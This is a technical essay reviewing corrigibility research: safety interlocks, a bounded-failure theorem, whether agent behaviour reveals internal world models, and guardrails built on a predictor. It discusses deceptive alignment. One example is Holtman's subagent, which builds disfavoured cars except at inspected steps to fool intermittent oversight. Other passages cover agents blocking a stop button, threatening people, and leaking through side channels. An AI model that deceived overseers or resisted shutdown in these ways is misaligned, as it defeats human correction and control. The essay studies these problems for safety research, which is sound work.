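Another agent has three *safety interlocks*, which stop it if somebody presses a button, if it has run for longer than a set time, or if the total reward it expects in its planning world exceeds a set maximum. The last interlock is meant to catch a sudden growth in the agent's power. The designers leave all three out of the planning world. If somebody presses the button there, the imagined agent can carry on acting, so the agent has no direct incentive to prevent a press.

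Until an interlock stops it, the real agent takes exactly the action that is best in the planning world. This claim is relative to the planning world, so it holds by definition, however poor $L$ is. The design also needs no balancing term. Overrated plans raise the expected total, so the last interlock becomes more conservative and stops the agent sooner.

The learned part can still bring the incentive back. In this design, a stopped agent sends a command to do nothing, and the machinery keeps working. If the button instead cut the power to the motors, an accurate $L$ would predict that commands have no effect after a press. The planning world would then include this loss of control, and the agent would have a reason to prevent it.

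Even with the original button, the planner uses $L$ to predict what would happen if the agent kept working after a press. The real agent never does this, so its records can't contain an example. They may contain earlier runs in which the factory stood still after every press. A learning system could wrongly attribute the stoppage to the press instead of the command to do nothing. Designers could reduce this risk by adding simulated runs in which the agent ignores the button, but these would be only as accurate as the simulator that produced them.

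Holtman describes how an agent could have an indirect incentive to block access to the button even if $L$ is accurate. An agent with the goal of making paperclips might consider threatening people into helping, and $L$ might correctly predict that threats work better once people can't reach the button. The agent would then block access before making threats. He also says the agent could damage its interlocks through mistakes by the learning system or random exploratory actions.

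### A theorem with error terms

Nayebi tries to prove an absolute claim about learned agents. The agent adds up five weighted utilities, ranked from deferring to people down to avoiding lasting side effects and, last, doing its task. The weights $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$ decrease steeply enough that no gain in the task utility, which is between $-B$ and $B$, can make up for a failure in deference, honesty or caution. The agent fails if it acts without waiting for approval, switches itself off, lies or causes a lasting side effect.

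The theorem has two error terms:

- $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the largest difference between the learned and the true weighted utility, over all possible histories.
- $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ is the amount of true utility by which the agent's policy falls short of the best policy.

For a game with one round, Nayebi proves that

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le \left(\frac{1}{\Delta_1} + \frac{1}{\Delta_2} + \frac{1}{\Delta_3}\right)\bigl(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}\bigr)$$

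The margins $\Delta_1$, $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_3$ are the least the agent loses by not waiting, by lying and by causing a side effect, respectively. If the weights are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.1, $B$ is 1, and the smallest possible side effect already incurs the full penalty of 1, the margins are 2.8, 2.8 and 0.8. If both errors are 0.001, the probability of a failure is then at most about 1%.

The proof works by replacing every action taken without approval with waiting. If the agent acts without approval with probability $P$, this replacement raises true utility by at least $P\Delta_1$. But no change can raise it by more than $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$, so $P$ is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}/\Delta_1$. The same argument works for lies and side effects. It doesn't use $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$, so the theorem remains true without the term $4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$.

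The hard part is therefore showing that $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ is small. Developers can't measure it directly, because they don't have the true utility. If they knew that the policy was within some $\varepsilon'$ of the best according to the *learned* utility, they could bound $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ by $\varepsilon' + 2\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ plus the loss from wrong predictions about the world. For a long plan, that loss can be as large as the simulation lemma allows.

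A low average error does not limit $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ either. In the abstract, Nayebi describes the learned utilities as accurate to a certain mean-squared error, but the theorem assumes a limit on the largest error. A learned utility that is wrong by 1 in one history out of 10,000, and otherwise exact, has a mean-squared error of 0.0001 and a largest error of 1. An agent that searches for high utility may well find that history.

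The version for $T$ rounds has to allow for the future, because waiting now might lead to lower utility later. Nayebi therefore requires each margin to exceed

$$\varepsilon_0 = \frac{2\gamma B_{\max}}{1-\gamma}, \qquad B_{\max} = \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + B\alpha_5$$

This condition is very restrictive. The margin for side effects is at most $\alpha_4$. The first three weights are all larger than $\alpha_4$, so $B_{\max}$ is more than $4\alpha_4$, and the condition can hold only if $\gamma$ is below 1/9. The margin for waiting lowers this limit to 1/11. Nayebi gives a limit of up to 1/3 and suggests clipping the rewards (cutting off extreme values) when $\gamma$ is higher. But if the clipped reward for each round is between $-c$ and $c$, no margin can exceed $2c$, and the allowance for the future is at least $2c$ once $\gamma$ reaches 0.5. Clipping therefore can't help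 when $\gamma$ is 0.5 or higher, and Holtman's simulations use a discount factor of 0.9.

When the condition holds, the limit on the probability of a failure is

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le \left(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + \frac{4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}}{1-\gamma}\right)\left(\sum_{j=1}^{3}\frac{1}{\Delta_j - \varepsilon_0}\right)\left(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{-t}\right)$$

With $\gamma$ below 1/11, the last factor exceeds 2.5 billion even when there are only ten rounds. To keep the probability of a failure below 1%, the combined error in the first bracket would have to be less than about four trillionths of $\alpha_4$. The requirement is this strict because late failures barely reduce discounted utility. An agent can lie in the tenth round and its policy still counts as nearly optimal.

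Nayebi also uses a meter from 0 to 1 to represent people's gradual loss of control. If no failure occurs, the theorem limits the probability that the meter rises above $\lambda$ to $e^{-\lambda^2/(2T)}$. For ten rounds ($T = 10$) and a $\lambda$ close to 1, this limit is about 95%, which is a weak guarantee.

The theorem's last part is meant to guarantee that people are better off with the agent than if they had shut it down at once. It applies only if the expected task utility in every round without a failure is at least $B$. But $B$ is the maximum, so the expected utility would have to equal $B$, and the formula then allows no error. The result for a single round doesn't have this problem. For example, the weights could be those above, with an expected task utility of 0.5 when no failure occurs and an expected utility of at least zero from immediate shutdown. The result then guarantees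 that the agent's expected task utility isn't negative as long as $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is at most about 0.17.

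## What behaviour reveals about internal structure

Holtman's proofs apply to any predictor whose outputs match those of a perfect simulator. Because the proofs use only these outputs, they don't support the assumption that such a predictor must also be a simulator inside, with parts that stand for the factory and the people near the button, and a process that runs them forward in time. Behaviour can still be evidence about structure, but the strength of that evidence depends on how big the machine is and how many different things it can do.

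### A machine that only looks things up

One of the two vacuum-cleaner programs read its actions from a table with four rows. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined the same method on a vast scale. Programmers store in a machine every sensible typed conversation that fits into an hour. Whenever a person types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints its next line. Its replies are always sensible, but it only searches a list. Block concluded that being able to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and that how a machine produces its replies also matters.

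A predictor could also be a table with a row for each history and action. The usual reply is that the table would be far too big. If an agent makes one of ten possible observations at each step, there are $10^{20}$ histories of twenty steps. At one byte per history, the table would fill 100 million one-terabyte drives. Eighty steps would need $10^{80}$ entries, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

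A real predictor that fits on one drive and is right about all $10^{20}$ histories can't have a separate row for each, so it must exploit some regularity in them. This doesn't refute Block, whose argument requires only a machine that is possible in principle.

But the regularity may have little to do with how the world works. The one-bit model that flips with every car gives the same outputs as a billion-state counter that reports only whether the number of cars is even or odd. The one-bit model never makes a mistake, yet nothing in it represents the number of cars. A machine's small size therefore shows that it is not a table, but does not show that it is a simulator.

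### The agent-structure question

Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, raised the same problem for whole agents in a 2019 forum post, *Does Agent-like Behavior Imply Agent-like Architecture?* An agent-like architecture might have a world model, a goal and a search over actions. Garrabrant said he did not know how to define agent-like behaviour or agent-like architecture. He mostly expected the answer to be no, but thought that trying to make the answer yes would help to clarify both terms.

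He did not count a giant table as a direct counterexample, because somebody has to find the right table among all the useless ones, and perhaps only a process with an agent-like architecture could do that. His longer version of the question therefore asks whether such an architecture must exist in the program, in its causal history, or in whatever process brought the program to our attention. This makes a positive answer more plausible but less useful to an engineer, since the only agent involved may be the programmer who wrote the table, with no agent inside the machine.

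Alex Altair (2024), in *Towards a Formalization of the Agent Structure Problem*, proposes to exclude lookup tables by limiting program length. Altair hopes to prove that any sufficiently short program that does well across a wide range of environments must be structured somewhat like an agent. The planned theorem still needs a definition of "structured like an agent" that does not simply refer back to behaviour.

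Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem shows only that a regulator which keeps its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. Such a policy might take the same action in every state, and few people would call that a model.

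### Recovering probabilities from choices

Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result, using an agent's success at many different goals as evidence. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the whole state and receives a goal as an extra input.

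A goal is either a chain of sub-goals, such as "reach the slow state at some point, tune the machine there, and find it fast in the next step", or a choice between several chains. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest chain. The agent must be competent at every goal up to some depth $n$, meaning that its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best chance any agent could have. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works inside or how it learned.

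Their procedure asks the agent to bet on what will happen. Take the machine that tuning can change from slow to fast, let its operator reset it to slow, and suppose that tuning succeeds with probability 0.3. The experimenter gives the agent this goal: either tune at once, and then get *at most* $k$ successes in the next ten attempts on a slow machine, or wait at once, and then get *more than* $k$. The first action commits the agent to one side of the bet. These are the chances of winning:

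| $k$ | At most $k$ successes | More than $k$ successes | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | Wait |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | Wait |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | Tune |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | Tune |

A perfect agent switches its choice at $k = 3$, so the experimenter estimates the probability of success as 3 in 10. (The published algorithm subtracts half a step and returns 0.25.) The experimenter needs only the agent's first action for each $k$, and doesn't have to look inside the agent or watch it tune the machine ten times.

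A less competent agent may change sides too early or too late. If $\delta$ is 0.5, the agent may choose the worse side as long as that side's chance of winning is at least half that of the better side. In the table, this condition holds for $k = 2$ and $k = 3$, but not for $k = 1$ or $k = 4$. The agent therefore changes sides at $k = 2$, 3 or 4, and the estimate lies between 0.2 and 0.4.

In general, if $p$ is the true probability of a transition and $\hat{p}$ the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

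$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Ten attempts correspond to a depth of 21, because each attempt takes two sub-goals and the opening action takes one. At that depth, with $p = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the error is at most about 0.2. To guarantee an error below 0.01, the same agent would have to handle about 4,200 attempts, a depth of 8,401. For near-perfect agents the error shrinks faster, roughly as $\delta/\sqrt{n} + 1/n$. Even an agent that usually fails reveals an accurate model if its goals are deep enough.

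Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a single randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, ten agents for each amount, and set them goals with depths from 10 to 600. At a depth of 600, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.155 for the agents with the least data to 0.031 for those with the most. The procedure worked even though every agent violated the theorem's assumption by failing completely at some goals.

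For the best-trained agents, raising the depth from 10 to 100 cut the error from 0.066 to 0.032, but raising it further to 600 cut it only to 0.031. The remaining error was probably the agents' own, because each agent had learned an explicit table of transition probabilities and planned with it. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model the agent already has, but it does not test whether agents without an explicit model acquire one.

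### Where the theorem stops

The theorem needs an agent that accepts many goals. An agent with a single reward function reveals much less. In the earlier example, the agent that tuned the slow machine would, with a discount factor of 0.9, tune it at *any* probability of success above zero. Watching it pursue that one goal would show that tuning sometimes works, but not how often.

The goals must also take more than one step. To bring about something in the next step, an agent only has to know which action is most likely to do it, not how likely that is. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can infer any limit on the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices. Their proof uses environments where all actions have the same effects, so every choice is optimal and reveals nothing about the probabilities.

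Rare events are another gap, probably the most serious one for safety. If an accident has a probability of 0.001 per attempt, the most likely number of accidents in 100 attempts is zero, with a probability of about 0.90. A perfect agent would make the same bets for every $k$ as it would if accidents were impossible. An agent can therefore be excellent at goals of this depth without knowing anything about the accident.

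The theorem also doesn't apply directly to Holtman's model, in which no state occurs twice, so the agent can't return to one to try again. Its requirement that every state be reachable excludes permanent changes, such as a button press that nobody can undo. The proof covers only agents that see the whole state, and Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent with partial information would have to learn about the parts it can't see.

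Even complete transition probabilities don't always determine what causes what. If a factory's warning light and siren always come on in the same step, the probabilities are the same whether the light triggers the siren or the siren triggers the light. An agent that pursues goals in this factory needs to know which triggers which only if it has to cope with a change such as somebody cutting the wire between them. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024) shows that agents that adapt to many such changes must have learned a causal model.

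### Recovering a model does not locate it

The policy in the theorem is an agent function, so every program that implements this function yields the same estimates. One of these programs is an enormous table that lists an action for each goal and history. An experimenter can work out the number 0.3 by finding the row where "wait" changes to "tune", even though no row contains that number and the program never predicts anything.

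The title's claim that agents "contain" world models is therefore a claim about information. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. Their procedure is also designed to find the true probabilities, not the agent's beliefs. To find the beliefs, one must instead assume that the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model. The same procedure then returns that model.

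Researchers who want to locate a model inside a network look at the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. They may train a second program, a *probe*, to read the position in a board game from the activations of a network that plays it. They then alter the activations, and if the network's moves change as if the position had changed, that is evidence that the network uses the representation. But a sufficiently powerful probe may compute the position itself, which makes it unclear whether the model is in the network or in the probe. The procedure of Richens and colleagues avoids this ambiguity because all its information about the environment comes through the policy, but it does not locate the model.

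Two agents with different internal structures can behave alike and still differ in whether anyone can make them corrigible. In forum comments on *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Holtman says that he would prefer to add his safety layer directly to a finished agent. This is fairly easy for an agent that searches through options and scores them with numbers, but he does not know how to do it for a neural network or a table.

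### A subagent inside the predictor

The internal structure that worries people most is a *subagent*, a part of the predictor that has its own goal and chooses the predictor's outputs to serve it. If the predictor matches a perfect simulator on every input, including hypothetical ones, a subagent can't change any output, so the agent that uses the predictor behaves exactly as the proof says. But it is hard to know whether the match is complete, because tests cover only some inputs, and a subagent might also have effects that bypass the outputs.

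Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, explain how such a part might arise. Training searches through possible programs for one that scores well. The program it finds may itself be an optimiser, which they call a *mesa-optimiser*, that searches for actions that score well by some objective. That objective may differ from the one used in training. If so, a mesa-optimiser that understands it is in training may do what training rewards to avoid being modified, and pursue its own objective later. For this *deceptive alignment* to occur, the mesa-optimiser must have an objective that extends beyond the next modification, understand the training process, and expect the threat of modification to end eventually.

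Holtman questions the last requirement with an example that he wrote by hand in his car-factory simulator. The subagent there values a petrol car at 1 and an electric car at 0. An overseer wants electric cars and inspects every $n$th action. If the overseer catches the subagent building petrol cars, it reprograms the subagent to prefer electric ones. In the traces, capital letters mark the inspected steps:

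| Inspections | Actions |
|---|---|
| Every 10th step | `pppppppppEpppppppppEppppp` |
| Every 7th step | `ppppppEppppppEppppppEpppp` |
| Every 2nd step | `pEpEpEpEpEpEpEpEpEpEpEpPe` |
| Every step | `PEEEEEEEEEEEEEEEEEEEEEEEE` |

When inspections happen at every tenth step, the overseer's records show the factory making only electric cars, although 23 of the 25 actions produce petrol cars. Intermittent inspections are enough to allow this mismatch, even though the threat of inspection never goes away.

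When the overseer inspects every second step, the subagent reveals itself at step 24 by building a petrol car. That car is worth 1 to it, and the reprogramming that follows loses it only one more petrol car, worth 0.9 after discounting. At step 22, being caught would have lost it 1.71, so it built an electric car. When the overseer inspects every step, the subagent gains nothing by pretending, so it builds its one petrol car straight away.

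The example shows that deception can be the best strategy for a subagent with these values and perfect foresight, but it isn't evidence that training produces such subagents. Holtman agrees with Hubinger and colleagues that even if an objective contains no incentive to resist correction, the trained agent may have one. Training selects for behaviour that scores well, and exact indifference to a button is easily lost. He still expects an agent trained for corrigible behaviour to be more corrigible than one that isn't.

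He also thinks that Hubinger and colleagues are too pessimistic. A computer has to calculate the objective during training, so it can often keep calculating it afterwards. A self-driving car could score its own driving by that objective and stop if the score fell unusually low. This would catch a subagent after it had begun to misbehave, which is useful unless the first misstep is a disaster.

### Would a subagent know where it is?

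A subagent that wants to influence the world needs some idea of how its choices affect the world. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that a subagent inside an imitation learner, a system trained to predict what a person would do next, probably wouldn't have one. They first point out that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, so a program that did so would be a very poor imitation. This assumes that the imitation stays accurate on the inputs that matter, and they therefore also examine six accounts of how it might fail.

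One of these stories starts from the fact that a good predictor may need a part that decides what to think about next. This part's goal is an accurate prediction, and it could predict better if it seized more computers. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part could model the effects of its choices in two ways. In the simpler model, a choice affects the computation only until the prediction comes out. The other model adds a physical computer on Earth, and the choices alter its states. Both models explain everything that has happened to the part so far, so a learner that favours simple explanations should settle on the simpler one.

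To compare choices, the part must be able to compute what would happen if it chose differently. A predictor of people might already have a detailed model of the Earth and its computers, but that model contains only the computer doing what it will in fact do. Connecting alternative choices to the model takes extra machinery, and nothing in the part's past experience favours developing it.

This is a good argument about a predictor trained once on records that it did not influence. It is weaker when developers train new predictors on data collected after they released earlier ones. Those records would show how predictions affect the world, and the larger model would then explain something that the smaller one can't.

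In another story, suggested by Christiano (2016), a predictor with a very broad set of hypotheses, like AIXI's, might give substantial weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are generating its data. Such beings could reproduce the data faithfully for years and then insert a well-timed error that serves their interests. Cohen and Hutter answer that the beings would have to pick our world from some distribution over worlds. They argue that a hypothesis in which the data come directly from that distribution makes the same predictions about the past without the beings, so it is simpler and gets more weight.

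Cohen and Hutter also reply to the argument for deceptive alignment. In a deceptive imitator, some part other than the deceptive subagent must still work out what a person would do, and during training the subagent only has to approve the result. A part that always answered "yes" would do just as well. Each training update alters the subagent's parameters, and the subagent can't prevent this because approving is its only safe move. They therefore expect training to wear the subagent away. They put less confidence in this argument than in their others, because it depends on the network's design and the two parts may share parameters. The argument also gives no rate of decay, so training might end before the subagent is gone.

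Planning inside a predictor is not itself a sign of a subagent, because any accurate simulator of a world with people in it has to compute what they will plan. If a simulated manager decides to order parts by email, the simulator's memory changes, but nobody receives an email. Cohen and Hutter point out that a plan becomes dangerous only if something carries it out.

Effects that bypass the outputs are harder to rule out. A predictor could give perfect answers and still send messages through its running time or electricity use. Cohen and Hutter consider this unlikely to start, because engineers design computers to keep computations contained and a subagent unaware of the outside world wouldn't look for a way out. But even an accidental effect matters for a proof that relies on equivalence, because a controller with a clock reacts to a late answer whatever caused the delay.

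### A predictor without aims

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to show in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that a certain way of training would rarely produce a dangerous predictor. Their design, the Scientist AI, estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior $P_n$, the set of probabilities that follow from a fixed prior and a fixed dataset of $n$ items. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes agency as resting on intelligence, goals and the means to act. The design is meant to be intelligent, with restricted goals and means to act.

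Before training, a separate process rewrites the data. It records most texts as claims, in the form "this author wrote that X", and states only measurements, proofs and the results of computations as facts. If an author writes about wanting to survive, the predictor learns something about the author but isn't trained to imitate the wish. The paper lists what this process must achieve but doesn't give an algorithm for it.

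Training never rewards a predictor for what happens after people use its predictions. The developers are not even allowed to choose between two versions by comparing their results in use. This excludes reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, because it rewards answers for their effect on the people who rate them.

After training, ordinary code turns predictions into actions. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a program that proposes to install a software patch. A guardrail uses the predictor to estimate the probability that the patch will cause specified harms, and blocks the patch if that probability is too high. A dangerous action would therefore get through only if the predictor underestimated the probability of harm.

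Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its use behind the guardrail would raise the risk of some serious harm above a set level. They sort all possible predictors into bands with similar training losses. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when one picks predictors by random initialisation, and let $C$ be the largest factor by which training can increase this share within a band. Then

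$$\Pr(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most $C \times R$, so the average over all bands can't be higher. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The main question is whether $C$ and $R$ are small. The paper argues that they are, but it doesn't measure either.

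The argument for a small $R$ is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, had already claimed that agentic predictors fill an exponentially small part of the space of predictors. If a harmful plan had to pass fifty guardrail checks, and the predictor had an independent one-in-ten chance of underestimating the harm in each, the plan would pass all fifty with a probability of $10^{-50}$.

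But errors in a neural network need not be independent. A single internal feature that lowered every estimate of harm could cause all fifty errors at once. If one trained predictor in a thousand had such a feature, then either $R$ was never close to $10^{-50}$, or training increased the dangerous share enormously and $C$ is huge. Bengio and colleagues allow for such accidental correlations in $C$, and argue that training gives them no advantage if it doesn't reward consequences. That is a good argument that training won't select for these correlations, but a weaker argument that they won't arise by accident. Sampling can't settle the question either, because a randomly initialised network almost never predicts well, so the bands that matter would be practically empty.

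The argument treats the predictor as a black box. A subagent, an ordinary error and a strange but sincere theory of the data all count as dangerous only through their outputs. Bengio and colleagues therefore don't need to find subagents, and a subagent that never changes an output doesn't count as dangerous. They do ask the predictor to explain its estimates in plain-language statements whose probabilities must be consistent with one another, but they concede that it could hold beliefs it can't put into words.

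The guarantee is also relative to $P_n$. If the dataset contains nothing about some hazard, a predictor that matches $P_n$ exactly will miss the hazard and still count as safe under the theorem. Bengio and colleagues leave such mistakes out of scope, along with misuse, the safety of the surrounding code and interactions between several predictors.

### Simulated people

Even if someone could check every output of a predictor, some of its properties would remain hidden, such as whether it causes suffering by simulating people in detail. Holtman suggests that this could be a kind of "virtual cruelty".

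His remedy is for the agent to model the futures it will reject in less detail, which it can sometimes do without changing any of its actions. In the car factory, the corrected agent's best plan is worth 185.6, and no step can be worth more than 20. A plan that begins by doing nothing is therefore worth at most 165.6, so the agent can discard every future that begins this way without working out what happens to anybody in it.

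To calculate the balancing term, the agent needs the value of the future in which it goes on making petrol cars after people have asked it to stop, so it can't discard that future. It could use a rougher estimate of that value, as long as it also plans with the same rough predictor.

Three predictors can return identical probabilities but compute them differently. One simulates each person in detail, another calculates with statistics about large groups, and the last reads a table. If a detailed simulation of a person can suffer, the first may cause suffering every time the agent plans, while the other two need not. Philosophers disagree about whether it can. Some hold that a process is painful because of how it is organised, whatever it runs on. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argues that simulating a mind does not by itself produce one, just as simulating a rainstorm does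 not make anyone wet.

Asking the predictors whether the people in a given future are in pain would not help, because all three give the same answer to every question. An inspector would have to look at the computation itself, and perhaps at its history. The table contains no simulated people, but whoever filled it in may have had to simulate them first.
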